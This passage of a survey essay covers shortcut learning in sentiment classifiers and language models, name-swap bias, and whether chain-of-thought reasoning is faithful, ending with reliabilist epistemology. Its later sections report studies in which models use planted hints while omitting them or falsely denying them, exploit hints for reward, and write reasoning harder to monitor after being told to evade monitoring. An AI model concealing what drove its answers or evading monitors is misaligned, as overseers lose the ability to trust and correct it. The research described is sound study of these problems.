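| InterpoLL | 78.8% | 61.2% | 84.7% | 73.9% | 55.2% |

For tweets and comments, every remedy considerably improved results for the minority group but lowered the average. On Amazon reviews, the task closest to sentiment, group DRO and DFR did no better than ordinary training, and InterpoLL gained only 1.4 points. But when Korakakis and colleagues trained on the Stanford film-review sentences and tested on sentiment data from elsewhere, InterpoLL raised accuracy from 87.2 to 90.1 per cent. It also helped models of up to three billion parameters on other tasks, though models of that size are small by current standards.

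In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and Ren (2025) also do without group labels. They look for spurious features in how examples cluster inside the model, and report, on image and text benchmarks, worst-group gains of more than 20 per cent over ordinary training.

### When a lower average is worth it

Ignoring a shortcut can lower average accuracy because the shortcut is useful on data that contains it. In the made-up test of 1,000 reviews, ignoring the title lowered accuracy from 85.5 to 85 per cent.

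Whether to accept that loss depends on how much the mixture of reviews might change. The accuracy of the classifier that relies on the title equals the share of *Titanic* reviews that are favourable, while the classifier that ignores the title is right 85 per cent of the time whatever that share is. Ignoring the title is therefore better when fewer than 85 per cent of the reviews are favourable. It can lower accuracy on these reviews by at most 15 points, if all of them are favourable, and raise it by as many as 85, if none are.

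A lower average accuracy may be worth accepting even if the mixture of examples never changes, because the errors may affect some people more than others. Korakakis and colleagues illustrate their method with a filter for abusive comments whose harmless training examples often contain "male" but rarely "female". If the filter removes someone's harmless comment about women, that person gets no benefit from its high average accuracy. But a website that only wants to predict next month's ratings from the same reviewers may have good reason to keep using the title as a predictor.

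A fall in accuracy does not itself show that a remedy has removed a shortcut. Ferreira and colleagues' forced model lost accuracy on both familiar and new kinds of review, so it did not become more robust. In their study, neither accuracy nor agreement with rationales on the original data predicted which models would do well on new reviews. Ross and colleagues warn of a similar problem in choosing λ1, since a model that uses the shortcut will score better on validation data that contains it.

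### Closing off one shortcut at a time

A model trained to ignore one shortcut may adopt another. Ross and colleagues built small artificial images that a network could classify using either of two rules, one based on the corner pixels and the other on the top row. The network consistently learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead and remained accurate. Both rules were equally valid for these images, but a network would have switched just as readily if the top row had been another misleading cue.

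The method can also search for alternative models without a person marking which inputs to ignore. After training a network, a program marks the inputs that most affected its output, trains another network to avoid them, and repeats the process. On the digits with patches, one repetition restored normal accuracy, although some later networks began to use the patches again. On newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity, the important words changed with each repetition and test accuracy was unstable. A person still has to examine the resulting models and choose the one with the best reasons.

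The choice of remedy affects which other shortcuts a classifier can still use. If someone marks only "Titanic" as irrelevant, the classifier can still recognise the film from "iceberg" or the names of its actors. Group DRO would discourage those cues too, because relying on them would produce errors on the same negative reviews of *Titanic*. But neither remedy would address "spielberg" in reviews of other films unless someone marked that name or made a group for it.

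## Do prompted language models take such shortcuts too?

Marking words, editing reviews and reweighting groups all require someone to train the classifier on labelled reviews. Many people now skip that step by pasting a review into a large language model, a network trained to continue almost any kind of text, and asking whether the opinion is positive or negative. Such a model did not learn a weight for "Titanic" from one collection of 1,000 reviews, but outsiders usually can't count how often the title appeared with praise in its training text, because companies seldom release that text.

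A model can still pick up shortcuts in several ways. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, includes much of what people have written online about famous films. The prompt may contain a few labelled examples in which an irrelevant word happens to go with one label. Fine-tuning on a smaller dataset can add correlations, and so can training on preferred answers, which may differ from rejected ones in length or stock phrases.

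### What a title tells a model

*Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) gives some idea of what current models can recall from a film's title. Its questions were meant to test whether models understood the films themselves, so the researchers also tested models without showing them the films. Given only the title and year, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 answered between 38.8 and 40.7 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. They did better on subjects that people often discuss, such as symbolism, than on specific visual details.

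Although this test did not measure sentiment, people also write a lot about whether films are good, so the models probably associate many titles with a reputation. A reader needs to know the film's reputation to interpret "as good as Titanic". That knowledge becomes a shortcut when it changes the label of a review whose own words already make the sentiment clear.

### The same sentence with another name

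The available tests of this kind swap the names of politicians, countries and companies, not film titles. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) put the names of 1,319 politicians into each of 450 sentences from European news. They left out sentences that a new name could make false or ungrammatical. Their example, that X "has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict", is equally favourable whoever X is.

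They asked seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, for the sentiment towards the politician in six languages. For each sentence, they measured how much the label varied with the name:

inconsistency = −Σ over labels of (share of names with that label) × log(share of names with that label)

This is the entropy of the labels, using logarithms to base 2. It is 0 if every name gets the same label, and 0.47 if 90 per cent get "positive" and 10 per cent get "neutral".

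Every model was inconsistent in every language. The models gave more favourable labels to politicians of the left and centre than to those of the right and far right, and in the Llama and Qwen families the larger model was more biased. When the researchers replaced each politician with an invented person of the same gender, age and country, the labels became more consistent and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. The models' associations with the real names had therefore misled them somewhat more often than they had helped. Even with invented names, women's names received slightly more favourable labels than men's.

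In the 2026 audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, which produced the scores for Google and PDVSA, a name's effect depended on the question, whereas naive Bayes gives each name a single weight. The models scored financial companies above the average company when judging product quality (+0.10) and below it when judging whether a company had broken regulations (−0.14). Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests, reduced the average size of the bias from 0.43 to 0.35 without changing its direction. The newer Qwen 3 models showed slightly more bias than Qwen 2.5 models of the same size.

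*BIPOLAR* (2025) compared sentiment scores for matching statements about Russia and Ukraine. Mistral gave too many negative scores to statements about Russia, while the closed models, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, tended to treat good news for Russia and bad news for Ukraine as neutral. The paper suggests that later training, such as training on human feedback, taught the closed models to tone down their answers on sensitive subjects. If so, a name's influence does not come only from pretraining.

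### A meaningless word in the prompt

A prompt often includes a few labelled examples to show the model what to do. This is called in-context learning, though the model's weights don't change. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted a shortcut in the examples. They used four examples per prompt and added a trigger to the end of those with one particular label. The trigger was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same trigger to test texts with the other label, so that a model relying on it would get them wrong.

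The table shows results for OPT, a family of open models from Meta. The changes are in percentage points.

| Parameters | Film-review sentences, original accuracy | Film-review sentences, word added | Film-review sentences, sentence added | Product reviews, sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 90.1% | −5.8 | −21.8 | −49.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 86.1% | −0.8 | −27.4 | −58.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 93.5% | −8.5 | −23.6 | −49.2 |
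| 13 billion | 96.0% | −20.6 | −33.7 | −34.6 |

Accuracy changed by less than 4 points when the triggers appeared only in the test texts, and usually by less than 5 when they appeared only in the prompt. The large losses occurred when the triggers appeared in both.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use such shortcuts. The film-review results roughly support this, but the product-review results are mixed. On product reviews, the largest OPT model lost the most when the trigger was a word (24.4 points) and the least when it was the sentence. When the task was to find the director's name in a sentence about a film, the larger of two GPT-2 models lost 44 points with one kind of trigger, while the largest OPT model lost fewer than 7. The smaller GPT-2 model's accuracy hardly changed on film reviews, but it started at 50.2 per cent, about the same as guessing,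 so it had little room to fall.

The four examples in a prompt, like He's six invented reviews, fit both a rule about the opinion and a rule about the trigger, and only the label names point to the opinion. Tang and colleagues found that adding more examples reduced the loss, but choosing better examples did not prevent it. A trigger in one of eight examples was enough to mislead the models. Writing the examples for one label in the style of Shakespeare or the Bible also misled them. This is closer to what might happen by accident if the favourable examples all came from one reviewer.

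Attribution can help here too. When the researchers hid the words of a prompt one at a time, much as LIME does, the trigger stood out as important.

GPT-2 and OPT are old models that weren't trained to follow instructions. Prompts today usually state the task in words, which should make the intended rule clearer, but this experiment can't show by how much.

### Topics that lean towards one label

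Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, studied whole topics instead of single words. On Yelp, for example, most reviews that mention food are positive. A model that has learned to connect food with praise may misread a complaint about a "Thai steak" even if neither word appeared in its training data. GPT-3.5 identified the topics in most of the reviews, and the researchers measured each model's bias as follows:

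bias = (accuracy on positive reviews with the topic − accuracy on positive reviews without it) − (accuracy on negative reviews with the topic − accuracy on negative reviews without it)

For ratings with more than two levels, the bias is an average over pairs of ratings. A bias of zero means the topic makes no difference, and a positive bias means it pushes the model towards positive ratings. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, had a bias of 12.1 points for music after training on ordinary IMDB reviews, where music mostly occurs in positive ones.

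Examples in a prompt had less effect than training. When every restaurant review about food in the training data was positive, DistilBERT's bias for food rose from −0.7 to 14.9 points. When GPT-3.5 was given a prompt with eight examples, in which all those about food were positive and the others were negative, its bias rose from 0.7 to 3.2 points. Lopsided prompts increased the size of GPT-3.5's bias for nine of the twelve topics tested in reviews, and never shifted it by more than 4 points.

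With a balanced prompt, GPT-3.5 still had a bias of 11.6 points for style and 9.5 for colour in shoe reviews. Zhou and colleagues regard this as a correlation inside the model, presumably from its earlier training. But their measure compares different reviews rather than edited versions of the same review, so differences between the reviews may explain part of the bias. A complaint about a shoe's style may be milder and harder to recognise than a complaint about a shoe that fell apart. DistilBERT, trained on ordinary shoe reviews, had the same bias for style, which fits this explanation, but its bias of only 1.4 points for colour doesn't fit.

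### Fine-tuning on seven kinds of cue

*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* tests what happens when a large model is fine-tuned on data with a planted shortcut. It covers seven kinds of cue, grouped into three classes: occurrence, style and concept. To plant a single word, for instance, the researchers added "honestly" to every five-star Yelp review, 75 per cent of four-star reviews, 50 per cent of three-star reviews, 25 per cent of two-star reviews and no one-star reviews. One test set kept this pattern and another reversed it. For the style cues, they used Llama 2 to rewrite the texts. For the concept cues, they used beer reviews, and the task was to predict the palate rating, which describes how the beer feels in the mouth.

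The table shows how many points of macro F1 each model lost when the researchers reversed the cue.

| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" (Yelp) | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Any of 15 similar phrases (Yelp) | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| A country or a city (Yelp) | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Formal or casual wording (Yelp) | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
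| Style of Shakespeare or Hemingway (Yelp) | 33.4 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
| Remarks on aroma or on appearance (beer) | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Opinion of the aroma (beer) | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

The Llama models usually lost much less than BERT, but Llama 3 lost more than BERT on formal wording and on the opinion of the aroma. The larger Llama 2 model lost more than the smaller one on every cue in the table. Its loss of 56.2 points on "honestly" was not statistically significant, so the result must have varied widely between runs. On a third collection, where the task was to recognise emotions, all three Llama models lost between 31 and 37 points when the texts imitated the two authors.

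A model whose score drops little when a cue is reversed does not always predict well. With the country and city cue, the smaller Llama 2 model dropped only from 45.9 to 41.6, but even when the cue was helpful it scored well below BERT's 65.2. It still did better than BERT once the cue was reversed, when BERT scored 31.8.

### The grammar of the request

A prompted model also has to interpret the request that comes with the review. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies whether models associate a sentence's subject matter with its grammatical pattern, meaning its sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, name, verb for "Where is Paris located?"

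The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2, an open model, on facts from Wikipedia, using a different sentence pattern for each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94 per cent of the facts correctly in the original wording and 93 per cent when antonyms replaced some of the words, even though this changed the meaning of the sentences. Accuracy fell to 40 per cent when the researchers used the pattern from another kind of fact. The pattern alone was not enough, since random words arranged in the right pattern gave only 13 per cent.

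The researchers then looked for the same effect in finished models, partly by asking for the sentiment of tweets. They tried various requests for each tweet and sorted the requests into those the model answered correctly, which they called "in-domain", and those it did not, which they called "cross-domain". They then replaced words in both groups with synonyms. After the replacements, GPT-4o was right 69 per cent of the time on the in-domain group and 36 per cent on the cross-domain group. GPT-4o-mini scored 100 and 44 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 33 per cent on both.

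The method itself produces some of this gap, because a slightly reworded request is likely to get the same result as the original, whatever the reason for that result. The tests also seem to have been small, since all of Llama 4 Maverick's scores on tweets are multiples of a sixth or a ninth. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that either model had trained on these requests. They tested no models that reason in writing before they answer. The experiment with OLMo 2 is much better evidence, but it concerns facts, not opinions.

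### What larger models have and have not been shown to do

Larger models rely less on some misleading cues and more on others. Pretraining may explain both. A model learns in pretraining what "honestly" means, which helps it avoid falsely linking the word to five-star ratings. But it also learns what people think of a politician or a company, and a larger network can absorb more of this. So a large model's success in ignoring a planted word gives little reason to expect it to ignore a famous name.

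None of these experiments shows that a model is unaffected by a cue. A test would need many swaps to show that, because a rare effect is easy to miss. If changing the film's title changes a model's label for one review in a hundred, there is still a 37 per cent chance that 100 swaps will produce no changes.

None of the studies described here measured how names affect the sentiment that the newest models assign to a text. The most recent name-swap results, from January 2026, cover open models such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, and Elbouanani and colleagues left out GPT and Gemini because of the cost. The latest results for closed models are from 2025 and cover GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 and the Claude and Gemini models of the time. The three models that answered questions about films from their titles are newer, but nobody asked them to judge a review.

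Testing a model by changing the film titles in reviews would require no access to its weights or training data. Current models would presumably label "Titanic was dull" negative whatever the title, so the test should use reviews that mix praise with criticism or give no clear verdict, where a film's reputation is most likely to affect the label.

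## Does a model's written reasoning show why it got the answer right?

A sentiment classifier returns a label, sometimes with a probability, but does not explain how it chose the label. A large language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Reading the chain of thought looks like a far easier way to find a wrong reason than swapping film titles in hundreds of reviews.

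A model's written reasoning is valid if its steps are correct and support the answer. Validity is separate from faithfulness, which means that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

An invented example has valid steps that are not the whole reason for the label. A reviewer who gave a film four stars out of five writes, "Spielberg's new film sags in the middle, but the ending is lovely." A model labels this positive and explains that the lovely ending outweighs the slow middle. The label is right, and the explanation cites the praise. But when someone replaces "Spielberg" with the name of an unknown director, the model labels the review negative and explains that the slow middle outweighs the ending. Either explanation is a sensible reading of a mixed review, but neither mentions the director, whose name is the only thing that changed. (Language models usually choose their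 words partly at random, so a careful tester would run each version many times before blaming the name.)

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, gives an example of invalid steps. Asked for 15 per cent of 80, a model writes that it multiplies 80 by 0.2 and gets 12. The answer is correct, but the model should have multiplied by 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16. The 12 therefore probably came from somewhere else, so these steps may well be unfaithful too.

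### Flawed steps behind correct answers

Advani tried to measure how often correct answers come with invalid steps. The study covers 10,734 pieces of written reasoning, or traces, from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered school science questions (ARC), mathematical word problems (GSM8K) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). Other language models scored each step 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. A trace's Reasoning Integrity Score is the average of its step scores, and Advani called a trace flawed if that average was below 0.8.

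The table gives the share of correct answers that had a flawed trace.

| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| Mathematics | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Combining facts | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average of the three | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

These percentages depend heavily on the threshold. Advani tried values from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flawed traces and avoiding false alarms. Measuring that balance requires an independent judgment of which traces are flawed, and the paper doesn't describe one. Averaging also makes the verdict depend on the number of steps. One wrong step in four gives a score of 0.75, which counts as flawed, while two wrong steps in ten give 0.8, which does not. In a two-step trace, a single partial flaw is enough for the whole trace to count as flawed. Advani calls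 the reasoning behind all these answers "fundamentally flawed", which is too strong for some of them.

It is also unclear which models judged the steps. The main text names GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which decided by majority vote and agreed fairly well on a sample of 500 steps (kappa of 0.657). The supplement instead names a DeepSeek model and a later Gemini model. It also includes a prompt that lets the judge answer only "yes" or "no" on whether a supplied context fully supports the step. A true statement based on a fact outside the context would then count as a flaw, which could partly explain why the rates are highest for questions that combine facts.

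Even if the judges were right about every step, the figure of 50 to 69 per cent would describe only three small models on three tasks. Advani cautions that the results may not hold for all small models, and they are even weaker evidence about frontier models, which are far larger and often trained specifically to reason at length. Advani also found that the rate can change with the prompt. Giving the models relevant facts raised their scores on mathematics and on combining facts, although for mathematics the facts supplied came from the worked solution. Asking the models to criticise their own reasoning usually lowered their scores.

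### Rewarding steps instead of answers

Training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't discourage faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, just as training on sentiment labels doesn't discourage a classifier from using a film's title. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared this kind of training with training on the steps. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and the same collection of word problems that Advani used later. For each version of the model, people examined the solutions to 200 problems it had answered correctly and marked the first major mistake in each, if any.

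The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers then either took the most common answer or used a reward model to choose one. An answer-based reward model was trained only on whether each solution's final answer was correct, and a step-based one was trained on people's marks on individual steps.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong final answers | Mistakes behind correct answers |
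|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for correct answers | Answer-based reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, then step-based reward model | Step-based reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Imitation, then answer-based reward model | Answer-based reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

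The first two versions' final-answer scores differ by only about one point, but the version rewarded for answers alone made mistakes in the reasoning behind its correct answers far more often.

The last row is surprising because an answer-based reward model did as well as one trained on people's marks. This model predicts after each step whether the solution will end correctly, and checking the steps so far is presumably a good way to do that. Its predictions agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be peculiar to their dataset.

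Annotators also disagreed about what counts as a mistake, even in school arithmetic. The 19.8 per cent in the first row is an average over the annotators. It would be 7.9 per cent if a mistake counted only when both annotators found one, and 31.7 per cent if either was enough. Advani's rates on the same collection were between 44 and 63 per cent. The models, the training and the judges all differed, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the gap.

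At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison on harder mathematics with a model based on GPT-4. People labelled 800,000 individual steps, and a reward model learned to predict those labels. It scores a whole solution as follows:

score = P(step 1 is correct) × P(step 2 is correct) × … × P(last step is correct)

This reward model scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so a solution with ten steps that are each 95 per cent likely to be correct scores only 0.60. On 234 questions from recent examinations, the solution it ranked highest had the right answer 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for an answer-based reward model and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer.

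Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so these figures show that checking steps helps to find right answers, but not how many of the chosen solutions contained mistakes. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained two answer-based reward models on the same solutions. For the first, any solution with the right final answer counted as correct. For the second, a large step-based reward model judged each solution and could reject a right answer that followed from a faulty step. The second model was noticeably better at picking correct solutions, so rewarding lucky answers had made the first one less useful.

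### Newer models and their judges

More recently, *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models, including Qwen3.7 Max, on sixty unpublished problems in graduate microeconomics, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. When the prompt asked for an explanation, 62.2 per cent of final answers were correct, and the reasoning matched the worked solution in 57.9 per cent of responses. A language model, Grok 4.3, graded the responses, and a second judge agreed with it on 97.6 per cent of a sample.

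The difference of 4.3 points is much smaller than Advani's figures, but it doesn't measure how often the reasoning was flawed. Akimitsu counted the responses with no explanation, about 7 per cent of the total, as failures of reasoning, which could account for the whole difference. On the other hand, the model may sometimes have reasoned correctly but given the wrong final answer, and each such case would offset one correct answer reached through flawed reasoning.

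Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, to each problem. Correct answers fell to 49.1 per cent and correct reasoning to 45.9 per cent, and models that reason at length by default were not detectably less affected. But the share of responses in which the answer followed from the written steps fell only from 85.9 to 84.6 per cent, so a reader who checked only for that would have missed most of the decline in correct answers and reasoning.

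Using language models to judge reasoning adds uncertainty. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to write a correct answer with a deliberately flawed reason, then had each model judge its own work. Agreement between the models' verdicts and what they had been told to write averaged 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the mismatches may have occurred because a model failed to write a flawed reason, not because it failed to recognize one, but a model that can't reliably do both is a doubtful judge of other models' reasons.

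### The hint that the text leaves out

A judge with a worked solution can check whether the steps in a model's reasoning are valid, but checking whether they are faithful requires knowing what influenced the answer. Researchers usually plant that influence themselves. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer attributed to an expert. The features changed the answers of those models, which are now several generations old, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

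In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. By Young's account, they put one of six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. The hints included a user's opinion, information hidden in the question's formatting data, and an answer that someone had supposedly obtained unethically. The researchers looked at cases in which the hint had changed the answer and computed

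rate of disclosure = changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all changed answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The texts that left out the hint were longer, on average, than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete. After further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a related finding that training on correct answers alone reduced faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy.

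Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the reasoning, and the rate of disclosure it found ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did.

Reasoning models write a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. Young searched both for keywords and found that about 87.5 per cent of the working texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. Young concludes that the models suppress what they have recognised. A short answer leaves out most of the working anyway, so the difference alone doesn't prove suppression. Still, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

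Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, so the test provides little evidence about correct answers reached for the wrong reasons. A study by Cornish and Rogers, which Young also describes, comes closer to testing this. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. If "helpful" hints are those that lead to the correct answer, the reasoning was least informative when the answer gave no cause for suspicion.

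### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints at a rate of 39 per cent in Anthropic's study and 74.8 per cent in Young's. The two studies used different prompts and different versions of the model, but the counting method also affects the rate. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) classified the same 10,276 texts in three ways. A search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found that 74.4 per cent mentioned the hint. Adding a panel of three language models to check the texts the search had missed raised this to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, used to check whether each text gave the hint as a reason for the answer, found that only 69.7 per cent did.

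| Kind of hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Formatting data | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| How the answer will be graded | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethically obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap is widest for opinions. A text can mention that a professor favours option B, then work through the chemistry and reach B as if the professor's view had played no part. The phrase search counts this as disclosure, but a stricter judge may not, because the text doesn't attribute the result to the professor's view. In the sentiment example, an explanation that began "This review of Spielberg's film is mixed" would mention the director without disclosing that his name had decided the label.

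The choice of method also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the twelve by the panel's count and seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, and a higher rate in a later study is not evidence that models have become more open.

### Incomplete or misleading

Some researchers think the hint test is an unfair measure of written reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that reasoning which omits a hint may simply be incomplete. A network's computation involves a huge number of operations, so any short account must leave things out.

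They tested three small models, whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of the changed answers. They then replaced all the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of the supposedly unfaithful cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent for one model and hint. Using a second method, which makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps, they found even more cases in two of the three models where the written reasoning mattered.

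Zaman and Srivastava also had the models write many explanations for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. With a professor's suggestion as the hint, this chance was close to 90 per cent for one model after 16 attempts, though it stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. For less conspicuous hints, extra attempts hardly helped. The 90 per cent sounds more reassuring than it is. If each explanation independently mentions the hint with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 does is

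1 − (1 − p)^16

which is already 0.89 when p is 0.13. A user who reads one explanation, as most do, would then miss the hint 87 times out of 100.

Their most interesting result is that a hint can act through the text without appearing in it. In the sentiment example, Spielberg's name might lead the model to write at length about the lovely ending, and those sentences might then lead it to the label "positive". The written reasoning would have helped produce the label, but it would not show why the model focused on the ending instead of the slow middle, which a reader would need to know to find the shortcut.

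Incompleteness doesn't account for every case, because models sometimes make false statements about their reasoning. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while demonstrably using the hint. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) objects to treating written reasoning as an explanation of the model at all, and estimates that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought did so. Zaman and Srivastava themselves do not claim that all written reasoning is faithful.

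METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defends written reasoning on more practical grounds. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that the reasoning might contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR compares the text to a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks requiring planning or memory for earlier steps. When a model can't do a task without its scratchpad, the scratchpad should reveal a good deal about how it did the task. A model probably doesn't need a scratchpad to label a two-line film review, so this argument gives less reason to trust its explanation of a sentiment label than to trust its working on a long calculation.

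Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) stated that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The model had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI based this largely on tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring, and it found the model better behaved overall than its predecessor. It still concluded that developers need ways to examine a model that don't depend on reading its reasoning.

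## When do correct answers justify trust in a model?

If a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached an answer, one option is to ignore the reasoning and count how often the answers are correct. People judge thermometers, weather forecasts and many medicines this way, and a well-developed philosophical theory supports the practice.

### The case for judging by results

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) traces the best-known form of reliabilism, a philosophical theory of justified belief, to a 1979 paper by Alvin Goldman. He held that a belief is justified if the process that caused it mostly produces true beliefs. Seeing, remembering and good reasoning pass this test, while wishful thinking and guesswork fail it. Goldman did not say exactly how often a process must be right, but presumably it must be well over half the time.

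The theory doesn't require people to understand the process. They could trust their eyes long before anyone had studied the retina. Likewise, someone who accepts a sentiment classifier's labels can have justified beliefs about the reviews without knowing which words it used, as long as the labels are usually right. Durán's *Beyond Transparency* (2026) defends computational reliabilism, a theory of this kind for algorithms, in which justification comes from outside the algorithm rather than from its functions and variables.

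The philosopher Alex John London also made a practical case in 2019 for putting accuracy before explanation, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to use these drugs because the drugs helped patients. Some treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand may misdiagnose more patients, so London wants evidence of some benefit that makes up for this.

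London also responds to the example of the hospital model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Its predictions were correct for patients who received the usual care, but nobody had tested whether it could identify who needs that care.

Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to another goal, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. They may be able to reach that goal more directly. For example, someone who suspects that a classifier gives lower scores to texts about women can measure whether it does without first getting an explanation of how it works.

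### Reliable on which reviews?

To measure how often a process is right, we must first decide what counts as the same process. Conee and Feldman, in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, argue that reliabilists need to explain how to decide this. In their example, Smith sees a maple tree through his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is one near his house. The process that produced his belief can be described as vision or as recognising a maple tree in good light, and the two may not be equally reliable.

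The classifier that uses the title "Titanic" has the same problem. In the made-up data, its accuracy depends on how one describes its task.

| Description of the process | Share of correct labels |
|---|---|
| Labelling film reviews | 85.5% |
| Labelling reviews that mention *Titanic* | 90% |
| Labelling reviews that mention *Titanic*, after the bad film | 10% |
| Labelling hostile reviews that mention *Titanic* | 0% |

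A hostile review of the new film fits all four descriptions. The classifier is right on 85.5 per cent of a mixture of reviews, but that gives no reason to accept its label on this one. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes global reliability, across all or many uses of a process, from local reliability, in situations like the one at hand. A shortcut can have high global reliability and still fail completely wherever its correlation is absent.

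Reliabilists have proposed several ways to choose the right description of a process. Jack Lyons defines the process by the mental procedures at work and the conditions that affect them, such as the lighting when someone looks at a tree. For the classifier, the presence of a famous title would be one of these conditions. But we can know this only if we know that the classifier uses titles, so applying this version of reliabilism requires evidence about the process.

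Some tests can't reveal that a classifier is right for the wrong reasons. In an example by Vogel, a driver called Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. She notes many times that the gauge reads full and that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge is accurate, although she has never checked the tank any other way. One diagnosis is that nothing she did could have shown the gauge to be wrong. A held-out test is much better, because its labels don't come from the classifier. But if every *Titanic* review in the test is favourable, the results on those reviews can't show that the classifier is relying on the title instead of the opinions.

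London accepts that a system's measured accuracy applies only to the conditions of the test. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have validated it, and developers to test it on several datasets until they find where its accuracy drops. This answers the objection if developers can tell which datasets to use.

### Right by luck

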